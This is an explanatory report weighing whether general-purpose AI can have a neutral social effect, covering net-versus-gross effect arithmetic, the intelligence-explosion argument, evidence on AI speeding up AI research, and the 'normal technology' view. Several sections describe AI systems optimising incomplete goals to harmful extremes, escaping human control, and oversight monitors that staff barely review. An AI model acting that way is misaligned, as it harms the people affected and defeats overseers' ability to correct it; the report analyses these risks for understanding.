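# Whether general-purpose AI can have a neutral effect on society

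## What a neutral effect would be, and what makes AI general-purpose

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) can do many different kinds of task, unlike a program built for a single job such as reading number plates. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how it will affect society, including whether its effect could be neutral, meaning neither good nor bad on balance.

Some writers doubt that general-purpose AI can have a neutral effect because it affects so many activities. A better zip fastener changes the work of people who make coats and tents and is slightly more convenient for everyone else, but it doesn't affect medicine, law or physics. An AI system that proves theorems, designs proteins and writes novels affects almost every activity that depends on thought. These writers infer that the net effect of general-purpose AI must be very good or very bad, a claim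 this report calls the extremes thesis. Some opponents of the thesis expect moderate effects, while others expect large gains and large harms that roughly offset each other. Still others regard AI as a tool with no inherent tendency toward good or harm, so that its effect depends on its users.

### Four things people mean by "neutral"

The zip fastener is an example of small-effect neutrality because it does little good and little harm. In offsetting neutrality, the benefits and harms are both large, but they cancel out. The technology might give a society very different jobs, medicine and politics from those it would otherwise have had, yet leave its members about as well off overall.

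Calling a tool value-neutral means claiming that it carries no values of its own and that only its uses are good or bad. That claim, true or not, doesn't determine how large the tool's effects will be or whether they will be good or bad. For example, if nearly everyone used a value-neutral tool well, its net effect would be very good.

People also say "neutral" when they don't know whether an effect is good or bad on balance. This describes their knowledge rather than a neutral effect. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance to an outcome worth +100 and an outcome worth −100, on some scale of human welfare. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, the same as for a technology that certainly does nothing. Yet the forecaster gives no chance to an outcome near zero, and so already accepts the extremes thesis and is unsure only whether the effect will be good or bad. Better information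 would move the forecast towards +100 or −100.

Two surveys of the field express this kind of uncertainty, but neither predicts that AI's good and bad effects will cancel out. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, judged it far from clear how large and lasting AI's effects would be, and whether they would be positive or negative for humanity. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report with 75 contributing experts, described a wide range of possible futures, "including both very positive and very negative outcomes".

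### Net effect and gross effect

A little arithmetic keeps these cases apart. Divide society into domains, such as science or culture, and for each one estimate the benefit *b* and the harm *h* that the technology brings, writing both as positive amounts. Then:

net effect = sum over all domains of (*b* − *h*)

gross effect = sum over all domains of (*b* + *h*)

The net effect can never be larger in size than the gross effect, so a small gross effect guarantees a small net effect. Small-effect neutrality therefore doesn't depend on good and bad effects happening to cancel out. But a small net effect can come with a gross effect of any size. The invented figures below show two technologies with the same net effect.

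| Domain | Better zip: *b* | Better zip: *h* | General-purpose system: *b* | General-purpose system: *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Science | 0 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Work | 0 | 0 | 30 | 38 |
| Culture | 0 | 0 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 92 | 90 |
| **Net effect** | **2** | | **2** | |
| **Gross effect** | **4** | | **182** | |

The general-purpose system has made science much better and culture much worse. People whose lives centre on science or culture would not call that neutral, even though the two technologies seem equally harmless when judged only by their net effects.

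The verdict on the zip is also more reliable than the verdict on the general-purpose system. Suppose the estimate of total harm is 5% too low in both cases. The zip's true harm is then 1.05 and its net effect 1.95, so the verdict stands. The general-purpose system's true harm is 94.5, and its net effect falls from +2 to −2.5. When the gross effect is large, an error that would be acceptable in most social science can reverse the sign of the net effect. Showing that large benefits and harms offset each other therefore requires far better measurement than showing that a technology does not matter much.

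The account has weaknesses of its own. It assumes that a proof, a lost job and a bad film can be measured on one scale. It also treats the domains as separate, although a war that AI helped to start would destroy benefits in medicine as well as add to the harms. And the gross effect depends on when harms are subtracted from benefits. Subtracting them within each domain first gives the general-purpose system net effects of +1, +25, −8 and −16, and therefore a gross effect of 50, compared with 182 in the full table. Anyone who reports a gross effect should say what level of detail they used to calculate it.

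### What any verdict has to fix first

Even with perfect figures for AI's benefits and harms, deciding whether its effect is neutral would require several choices. People who seem to disagree about AI have sometimes only made those choices differently.

The first is the baseline, the course of events against which the effect is measured. It might be a world that never builds general-purpose AI, or one that builds it later and under stricter rules. Using the present as the baseline is a common mistake, because it credits AI with improvements that would have come anyway. Clarke and Whittlestone distinguish scientific breakthroughs that AI merely brings forward from those that people could not practically have reached without it. Their example of a removed obstacle is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that made breakthrough progress on predicting how proteins fold, a problem biologists had struggled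 with for years. If scientists would have reached a result ten years later without AI, the benefit is being able to use it ten years earlier, but if they would never have reached it, the benefit is the result's entire value.

Judging whether AI's effect is neutral also requires deciding whose welfare counts. Clarke and Whittlestone describe both an AI system that predicted breast cancer risk from mammograms more accurately than radiologists and the use of facial recognition to surveil Uighurs and other minorities in China. Adding these effects together means assuming that a benefit to one group can make up for harm to another. Many people reject that assumption, and for them a total of zero would not show that nothing bad had happened on balance. The result also depends on whether the total covers one country, everyone now alive, or later generations. Clarke and Whittlestone also raise the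 case of digital people, computer simulations of persons who might be as conscious as humans, and leave open whether a world with them would be better or worse than today's.

Whether a technology's effect is neutral also depends on the time span. Suppose a technology reduces society's welfare by 5 units in each of its first ten years, while workers retrain and institutions adapt, and adds 1 unit in every year after that. Its total effect is bad after 20 years (−40), neutral after 60 (zero) and good after 100 (+40). Clarke and Whittlestone care about effects that are still present perhaps a hundred years after the decision to develop or deploy a system. Their list includes lock-in, where society reaches a state that lasts for a very long time, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. An economist who studies wages over five years can reach a different conclusion and both can be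 right, because they are answering different questions.

Finally, neutrality can be judged for a single system or for AI as a whole. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its competitor OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI puts its model 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. If those figures are roughly right, few users would have lost much for long had Anthropic withheld Claude Fable 5.2. The effect of one release can be close to zero when the baseline assumes that competitors carry on. Adding up these near-zero effects doesn't give the effect of AI as a whole, because each is small only on the assumption that the other systems exist.

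### General-purpose technology and general-purpose AI

The extremes thesis leans on the word "general-purpose", which has one meaning in economics and another in law.

The economic term "general-purpose technology" comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Their *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995, gives such a technology three defining characteristics. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the first two as spreading to most sectors and improving over time, which keeps lowering costs. The third is that the technology prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet as examples, along with the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.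 The term therefore covers ways of organising work and bodies of knowledge as well as machines.

The third mark makes the overall effect harder to measure. If a chemist uses an AI system to find a drug, and the drug later saves lives or causes injuries, some part of those results counts as an effect of the AI system, but there is no obvious rule for deciding how large a part. The number of effects to count also keeps growing as long as people keep inventing things with the technology.

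Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A general-purpose AI system is one that builds on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other AI systems. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the trained network that produces its answers is a model. The article sets no minimum number of tasks, so "wide" and "significant" remain matters of judgement.

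A model can meet the legal definition on the day it goes on sale. Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends on what millions of people and firms then do with it, which takes years to observe. Clarke and Whittlestone therefore wrote of AI's *potential* as a general-purpose technology. Because the two definitions differ, showing that a system can do almost anything is not enough to show that it will change almost everything.

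Official documents on general-purpose AI also don't measure its net effect. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it bases its idea of "systemic risk" on negative effects and the reach of the most capable models. Bengio's report says it does not aim to assess all of the technology's effects on society, including its benefits. Both documents are useful for the harm column of the table, but a reader who took either for a full account would conclude that general-purpose AI is bad simply because the documents focus on harm.

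### What the strongest systems can do in late 2026

Current systems cover much of the range in the opening example, though a lot of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of September 2026, OpenAI claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and says that it helped solve long-standing open problems. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits its model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and designing three working electronic devices. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model under restricted access, accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells. AI systems have also begun to do physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s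 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate.

The same systems are less dependable than their best results suggest. IBTimes UK reports that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra answered only 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. Outside testers also found uneven skill. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran the newest models on 206 tasks in eleven domains, from chip design and biology to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Their test cannot measure how far AI has spread, because they picked domains where AI should matter most and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. They argue that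 AI's impact is far from evenly spread across the economy and will become less even, because many tasks already cannot justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. If they are right about prices, a system could be able to do nearly every kind of intellectual work and still, for some time, change only the parts of the economy where that work is worth paying for.

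## The case that the effect must be very good or very bad

The argument that general-purpose AI must have a very good or very bad effect predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. "There would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion," Good concluded. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition implies the bad extreme, since a machine with such abilities would be a threat if people could not control it.

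Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that a machine much more intelligent than people could protect them from other catastrophes or cause one itself. The outcome would depend on the machine's goals, he argued, and high intelligence doesn't guarantee good ones. The physicist Stephen Hawking, opening a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his "most important century" essays of 2021 that AI able to automate science and technology could lead to a deeply unfamiliar future within decades. He left open whether that future would be good, and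 asked his readers to be vigilant.

Other writers expect only one of the extremes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), reasons that human intelligence has improved nearly every part of life and that machine intelligence will add to it. He regards AI as code that people own and control, with no wish to harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, and so cannot choose the goals that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would end up with. Andreessen agrees with them that the effect will be enormous, but they disagree about whether a very capable system would have goals of its own.

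### Four premises

Most of these writers' reasoning fits into four premises, though they don't share one formal argument. "Optimisation" here means searching for the action that scores highest on some goal.

1. Intelligence is an input to every other technology.
2. AI can speed up its own development, and so can come to far exceed human ability.
3. Powerful optimisation leaves no stable middle between a very good world and a very bad one.
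4. The results last.

The claims about inputs and self-improvement concern only the size of the effect. The claim about optimisation rules out a mixture of good and bad, and the claim about duration, which depends on lock-in, implies that later generations could not undo the result.

### Intelligence as an input to everything

Clarke and Whittlestone describe four ways AI could speed up science. It could make scientists more productive, free workers from other jobs to do research, or raise economic growth and so increase the money available for science. It could also take over parts of research, using software that people can copy and run at all hours. They expect this last change to have the most dramatic effects. Faster progress in biotechnology would help both people who develop vaccines and people who want to engineer a pathogen.

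AI could also be an input to everything without being the input in shortest supply. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients. An AI system that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight, however intelligent the system was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. AI systems could become much better at the optimisation problems of AI research without improving as much at the wider range of tasks that the economy pays for.

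A very large gross effect can leave a small net effect, and when domains are independent, having more of them tends to make the net effect smaller relative to the gross effect. If 100 domains each gain or lose 1 unit on a coin toss, the gross effect is 100, but gains and losses mostly cancel, and the net effect is typically about 10 (the square root of 100) in either direction. With 10,000 domains, the gross effect is 10,000 and the typical net effect is about 100, or 1% of the gross effect instead of 10%. So even if AI affects every domain, that alone doesn't show that its net effect must be very good or very bad. Something would also have to push most domains in the same direction.

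Supporters of the thesis have candidates for that common cause. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose their power. In both cases, one actor decides what happens to medicine, work and culture. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without any such actor emerging, and their views of the result range from highly optimistic to pessimistic. The groups overlap, and many experts hedge between them. The extremes thesis depends on whether a system powerful enough to decide the outcome in every domain will exist, and the possibility of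 AI self-improvement bears on that question.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In his chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Starting from one improvement, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …. If *k* is below 1, this total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. When *k* is 1.0006, the total grows without limit. Even a strong feedback loop therefore dies out if *k* is below 1.

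*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a similar threshold. Its "recursive reproduction number" measures the strength of the feedback against how quickly further progress gets harder, and improvements compound only when the number exceeds 1. In this model, progress can be rapid below the threshold, and a system can cross it before anyone sees progress accelerate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists things that could hold the loop back even when the feedback is positive, including energy, hardware, the time experiments take and human decisions.

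Cunningham and colleagues put the condition into terms that a company could measure. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given ability. The quantity of interest is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when *A* rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. Two loops contribute to it:

total response = direct effect of *A* on the pace + (effect of *A* on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the pace)

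The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The product in brackets is the loop that interested Good, in which better algorithms give a more capable AI that finds better algorithms. If the total is above 1, the growth rate of *A* keeps rising with no extra people or chips, which the authors call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, growth slows unless someone keeps adding people or chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so the total can exceed 1 only if the loop through AI adds enough. On this model, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because ideas may get harder to find even if machines do all the research.

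The paper, dated 15 September 2026, includes a rough calibration that measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%, enough to double it every five points. The paper estimates that the increase has been about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents, which doubles productivity about every eight points. It concludes that AI had not reached self-sustaining acceleration, but calls the data and the model highly uncertain and reports ample evidence that the 9% was rising.

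Seven weeks later METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, published the most detailed outside study so far of one company's research, after its staff had spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that, overall, the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

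METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

Staff at Anthropic still set the overall direction of its research and decide whether large training runs and releases go ahead. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the company's estimate that AI "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves.

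The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger number from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR gave the polls very little weight, but a factor of 12 for individuals is compatible with a factor of 2 for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time. Automating the remaining 45% would therefore bring a far larger gain than anything so far.

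None of this demonstrates self-sustaining acceleration. If AI had doubled researchers' productivity once, progress would move from one steady pace to another twice as fast. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean that the pace kept rising while staff and computing power stayed fixed, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing. According to Infobae, METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It added that the estimate could be too low if AI automates more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress within 12 months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

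Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models.

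Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities must improve, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed it. In the filing, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based that decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

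Crossing this line would still be some way from Good's explosion. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds, and no published evidence yet settles whether it will. Faster research is also not a catastrophe in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

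Researchers disagreed about the final step even before these results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviewers had invited 182 researchers and found some of them by searching for papers on self-improvement, so the 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

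### Why strong optimisation might leave no middle

In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason to doubt that a very capable system would have a moderate effect if it pursued moderate ends. A system that can change many variables, but whose goal includes only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values, because any small gain on the goal outweighs whatever happens to the variables left out. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be terrible for them, even though nobody intended harm and the system did exactly what its goal required.

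In a toy example of the mechanism, an AI system splits 10 units of resources between *x* and *y*. The true value of a split to people is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the system's reward counts only *x*. The system starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 9 and moves resources from *y* to *x*.

| Split (*x*, *y*) | System's reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1 | 2.20 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 |
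| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 9.99 | −2.30 |

Up to (5, 5) the system makes people better off, and anyone watching would have reason to approve of it. By (9, 1) that gain is gone. The last 0.09 units of reward in the table come with a loss of true value more than twice as large as the gain from the whole first half of the process. Mild optimisation can therefore help where strong optimisation of the same goal does harm, so a weak system's good record is poor evidence about a strong one.

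Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the system's reward depends on only some of those attributes. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete goal indefinitely makes the true value arbitrarily low. The toy case behaves this way because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

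The disaster in the toy case depends heavily on those conditions. If the true value is instead √*x* + √*y*, it falls only from 4.47 at (5, 5) to 3.16 at (10, 0), a loss of 29%. The disaster also requires *y* to be something people can't do without, such as breathable air, rather than a wide choice of novels. If a law keeps *y* at 2 or above in the original case, the system stops at (8, 2), where the true value is 2.77, which is worse than the best split but far from a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise found that people do better if they can update the system's goal as it runs.

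The outcome also depends on resources. Suppose the system is so productive that there are 100 units to divide instead of 10. Even the lopsided split (99, 1) has a true value of 4.60, which is higher than the previous maximum of 3.22. People would be worse off overall only if *y* fell below about 0.25. With a goal that counted both *x* and *y*, the system would choose (50, 50), worth 7.82. In this model, the very good outcome therefore requires both a large increase in resources and a goal that leaves out nothing essential, while an incomplete goal is enough for the very bad one.

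The claim that there is no stable middle holds only if an AI's goal omits something essential, the AI optimises for that goal with no effective limit, and nobody can correct it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to meet all three conditions. A chatbot that a company can retrain or switch off doesn't meet them, even if it covers many subjects.

### Objections and replies

That last point is the strongest objection to the thesis as people usually state it. The argument starts from generality, but self-improvement and unlimited optimisation come from a different property, superintelligence. A system can meet the EU's definition of general-purpose AI without being able to overrule anyone. Those who expect slow change, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), can therefore accept that AI will reach every sector and still reject the claim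 that its effect must be extreme. A defender can reply that leading companies are trying to build superintelligence and that METR's findings make their success seem more likely. This reply has force, but it narrows the thesis to the claim that general-purpose AI will have an extreme effect if it becomes superintelligent.

Another objection is that institutions can correct course before matters go that far. In an essay that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the size of the risks depends largely on AI developers and the governments and publics that oversee them. He thinks the right choices can make those risks very small. In the toy case, this amounts to setting a minimum for *y*. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully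 inadequate for superintelligence.

Correction also takes people who notice the problem in time. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which staff review about 50. Governments are further from the work, and Clarke and Whittlestone describe a "pacing problem" in which developers know more than regulators, can pay more for talent, and lobby to keep rules that suit them. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, during the same weeks that METR was finding that his company had doubled its pace. Correction is still possible, but the objection depends on institutions keeping up with faster AI development, and their record so far gives only weak grounds to expect that.

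The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe a wider set of outcomes in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). They ask whether AI progress will stall, whether civilisation will continue in a recognisable form if progress continues, and whether the result will be good or bad.

| World | Does AI progress fizzle? | Is civilisation still recognisable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Yes | Significant but disappointing |
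| Futurama | No | Yes | Good |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Bad |
| Singularia | No | No | Good |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Bad |

Singularia and Paperclipalypse are the extremes that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. AI-Fizzle, if possible, is a counterexample to the thesis. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, which has changed the world much less than its early admirers hoped. A defender of the thesis could answer that the doubled pace at Anthropic makes a fizzle less likely than it looked in 2023. That is a fair point about technical progress, but a system that improves quickly at well-specified tasks could still disappoint in hospitals and schools.

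Futurama and AI-Dystopia are harder to reconcile with the thesis. They rest on similar technical assumptions but differ in how well people live with the results, such as how widely they share the wealth and how much surveillance they permit. Those assumptions allow a society to mix the two. A country could have Futurama's medicine and AI-Dystopia's surveillance, and its people could reasonably disagree about whether they were better off.

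## The case that the effect will be moderate and gradual

Some researchers expect AI to change society about as fast as electricity or the internet did, which would rule out sudden extreme effects, good or bad. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades to arrive.

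Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't mean they expect its effects to be small, as some readers have assumed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up they wrote five months later, they say that they would ideally have titled the original "AI as Technology" and that their expectations about jobs are at the aggressive end of what economists predict. A gradual effect can also grow large. If AI added half a percentage point to productivity growth each year, few people would notice in any single year, but after 50 years productivity would be about 28% higher than without AI.

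They also do not predict that the net effect will be good. They think the social effects of a powerful technology depend on how people and institutions use it, which makes those effects harder to forecast than the technology itself. Their example is chatbots. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the delusions that some users developed with flattering chatbots, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised by September 2025. Their account of the pace of change therefore leaves open whether the net effect will be good or bad.

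### Why the slow stages set the pace

Narayanan divides the path from a laboratory result to a change in society into four stages. He explained them in an interview with the publisher O'Reilly. His World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, add the obstacles that slow each stage and a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
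| Invention: models gain new abilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | AI must now learn from real-world use |
| Product development: companies turn models into usable tools | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the tool helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption: people find uses and learn the risks | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time |
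| Adaptation: organisations, laws and norms change | Software made to fit each customer | Economic indicators | Firms must reorganise and legislators must act |

A model can do very well at the first stage and still be of little use at the second. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the essay, argues more generally that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex work professionals do.

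Adaptation takes longest. Today a software company writes one program for thousands of business clients, who adjust their work to fit it. Narayanan expects that if AI could write complex software from a short description, developers would instead sit down with each client and generate a program for a particular team. That would change what a software company sells and whom it employs, and he expects the change to take decades however quickly the models improve. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

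Better models speed up only the stages limited by model quality. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI helps with parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or some other outside constraint holds up the rest. They also think slow adoption holds back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads.

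This is why Narayanan and Kapoor give little space to the self-improvement that is central to the extremes thesis. An AI system that redesigned itself would still face external limits, such as laws, customers and the time experiments take. They admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic don't show that AI has achieved it, but they should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident.

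Narayanan and Kapoor's account applies less well to AI companies themselves, because most of the barriers it describes slow a developer's customers. A developer that uses its own model for its own research faces few of them, since it needs no sales team and its staff know the model better than any client could. If a system became dangerous inside the company that built it, slow adoption in hospitals would not protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor address that risk with a separate argument, that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals. They acknowledge that a reader can accept their economic claims without accepting their claims about safety.

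### How quickly people are taking AI up

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users and that a year later the number had apparently grown only to 200 million. The social network Threads grew at least as fast at first and then proved something of a disappointment. They argue that the economic effect of a tool depends on how long people use it and what they use it for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

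Nearly a year after OpenAI first released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of people on the free version of ChatGPT used one on a given day, and fewer than 7% of paying customers did. Narayanan takes this as evidence that habits change more slowly than technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides for itself when a question needs long reasoning. This weakens the example, because one change to the product removed a delay that had looked like a matter of human habit. Rewriting a hospital's procedures is harder, though, and an automatic switch can't do it.

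According to the slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan roughly estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about 25% more done in the hours when they use AI (3.5% × 25% = 0.875%). A gain that is easy to see in a trial of one tool would therefore be hard to see in a country's statistics.

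### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

In April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in 2027. *AI 2027* uses the term for systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply.

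That November, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks are taken over by AI can usually move to other tasks, and some other part of the work becomes the bottleneck. They also agreed that nothing would be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

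They still disagree about whether strong AGI is near. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than their April dates. They expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need a long period of learning from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

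High test scores can't settle this dispute, because both sides predicted them. They wrote jointly that AI might match or beat the best human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail to book a flight in 2029. OpenAI's claim of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fits both views. The two sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction looks less likely to hold, because by late 2026 Anthropic was crediting its model with solving two open problems in physics. How far this counts against the prediction depends on how much the physicists contributed.

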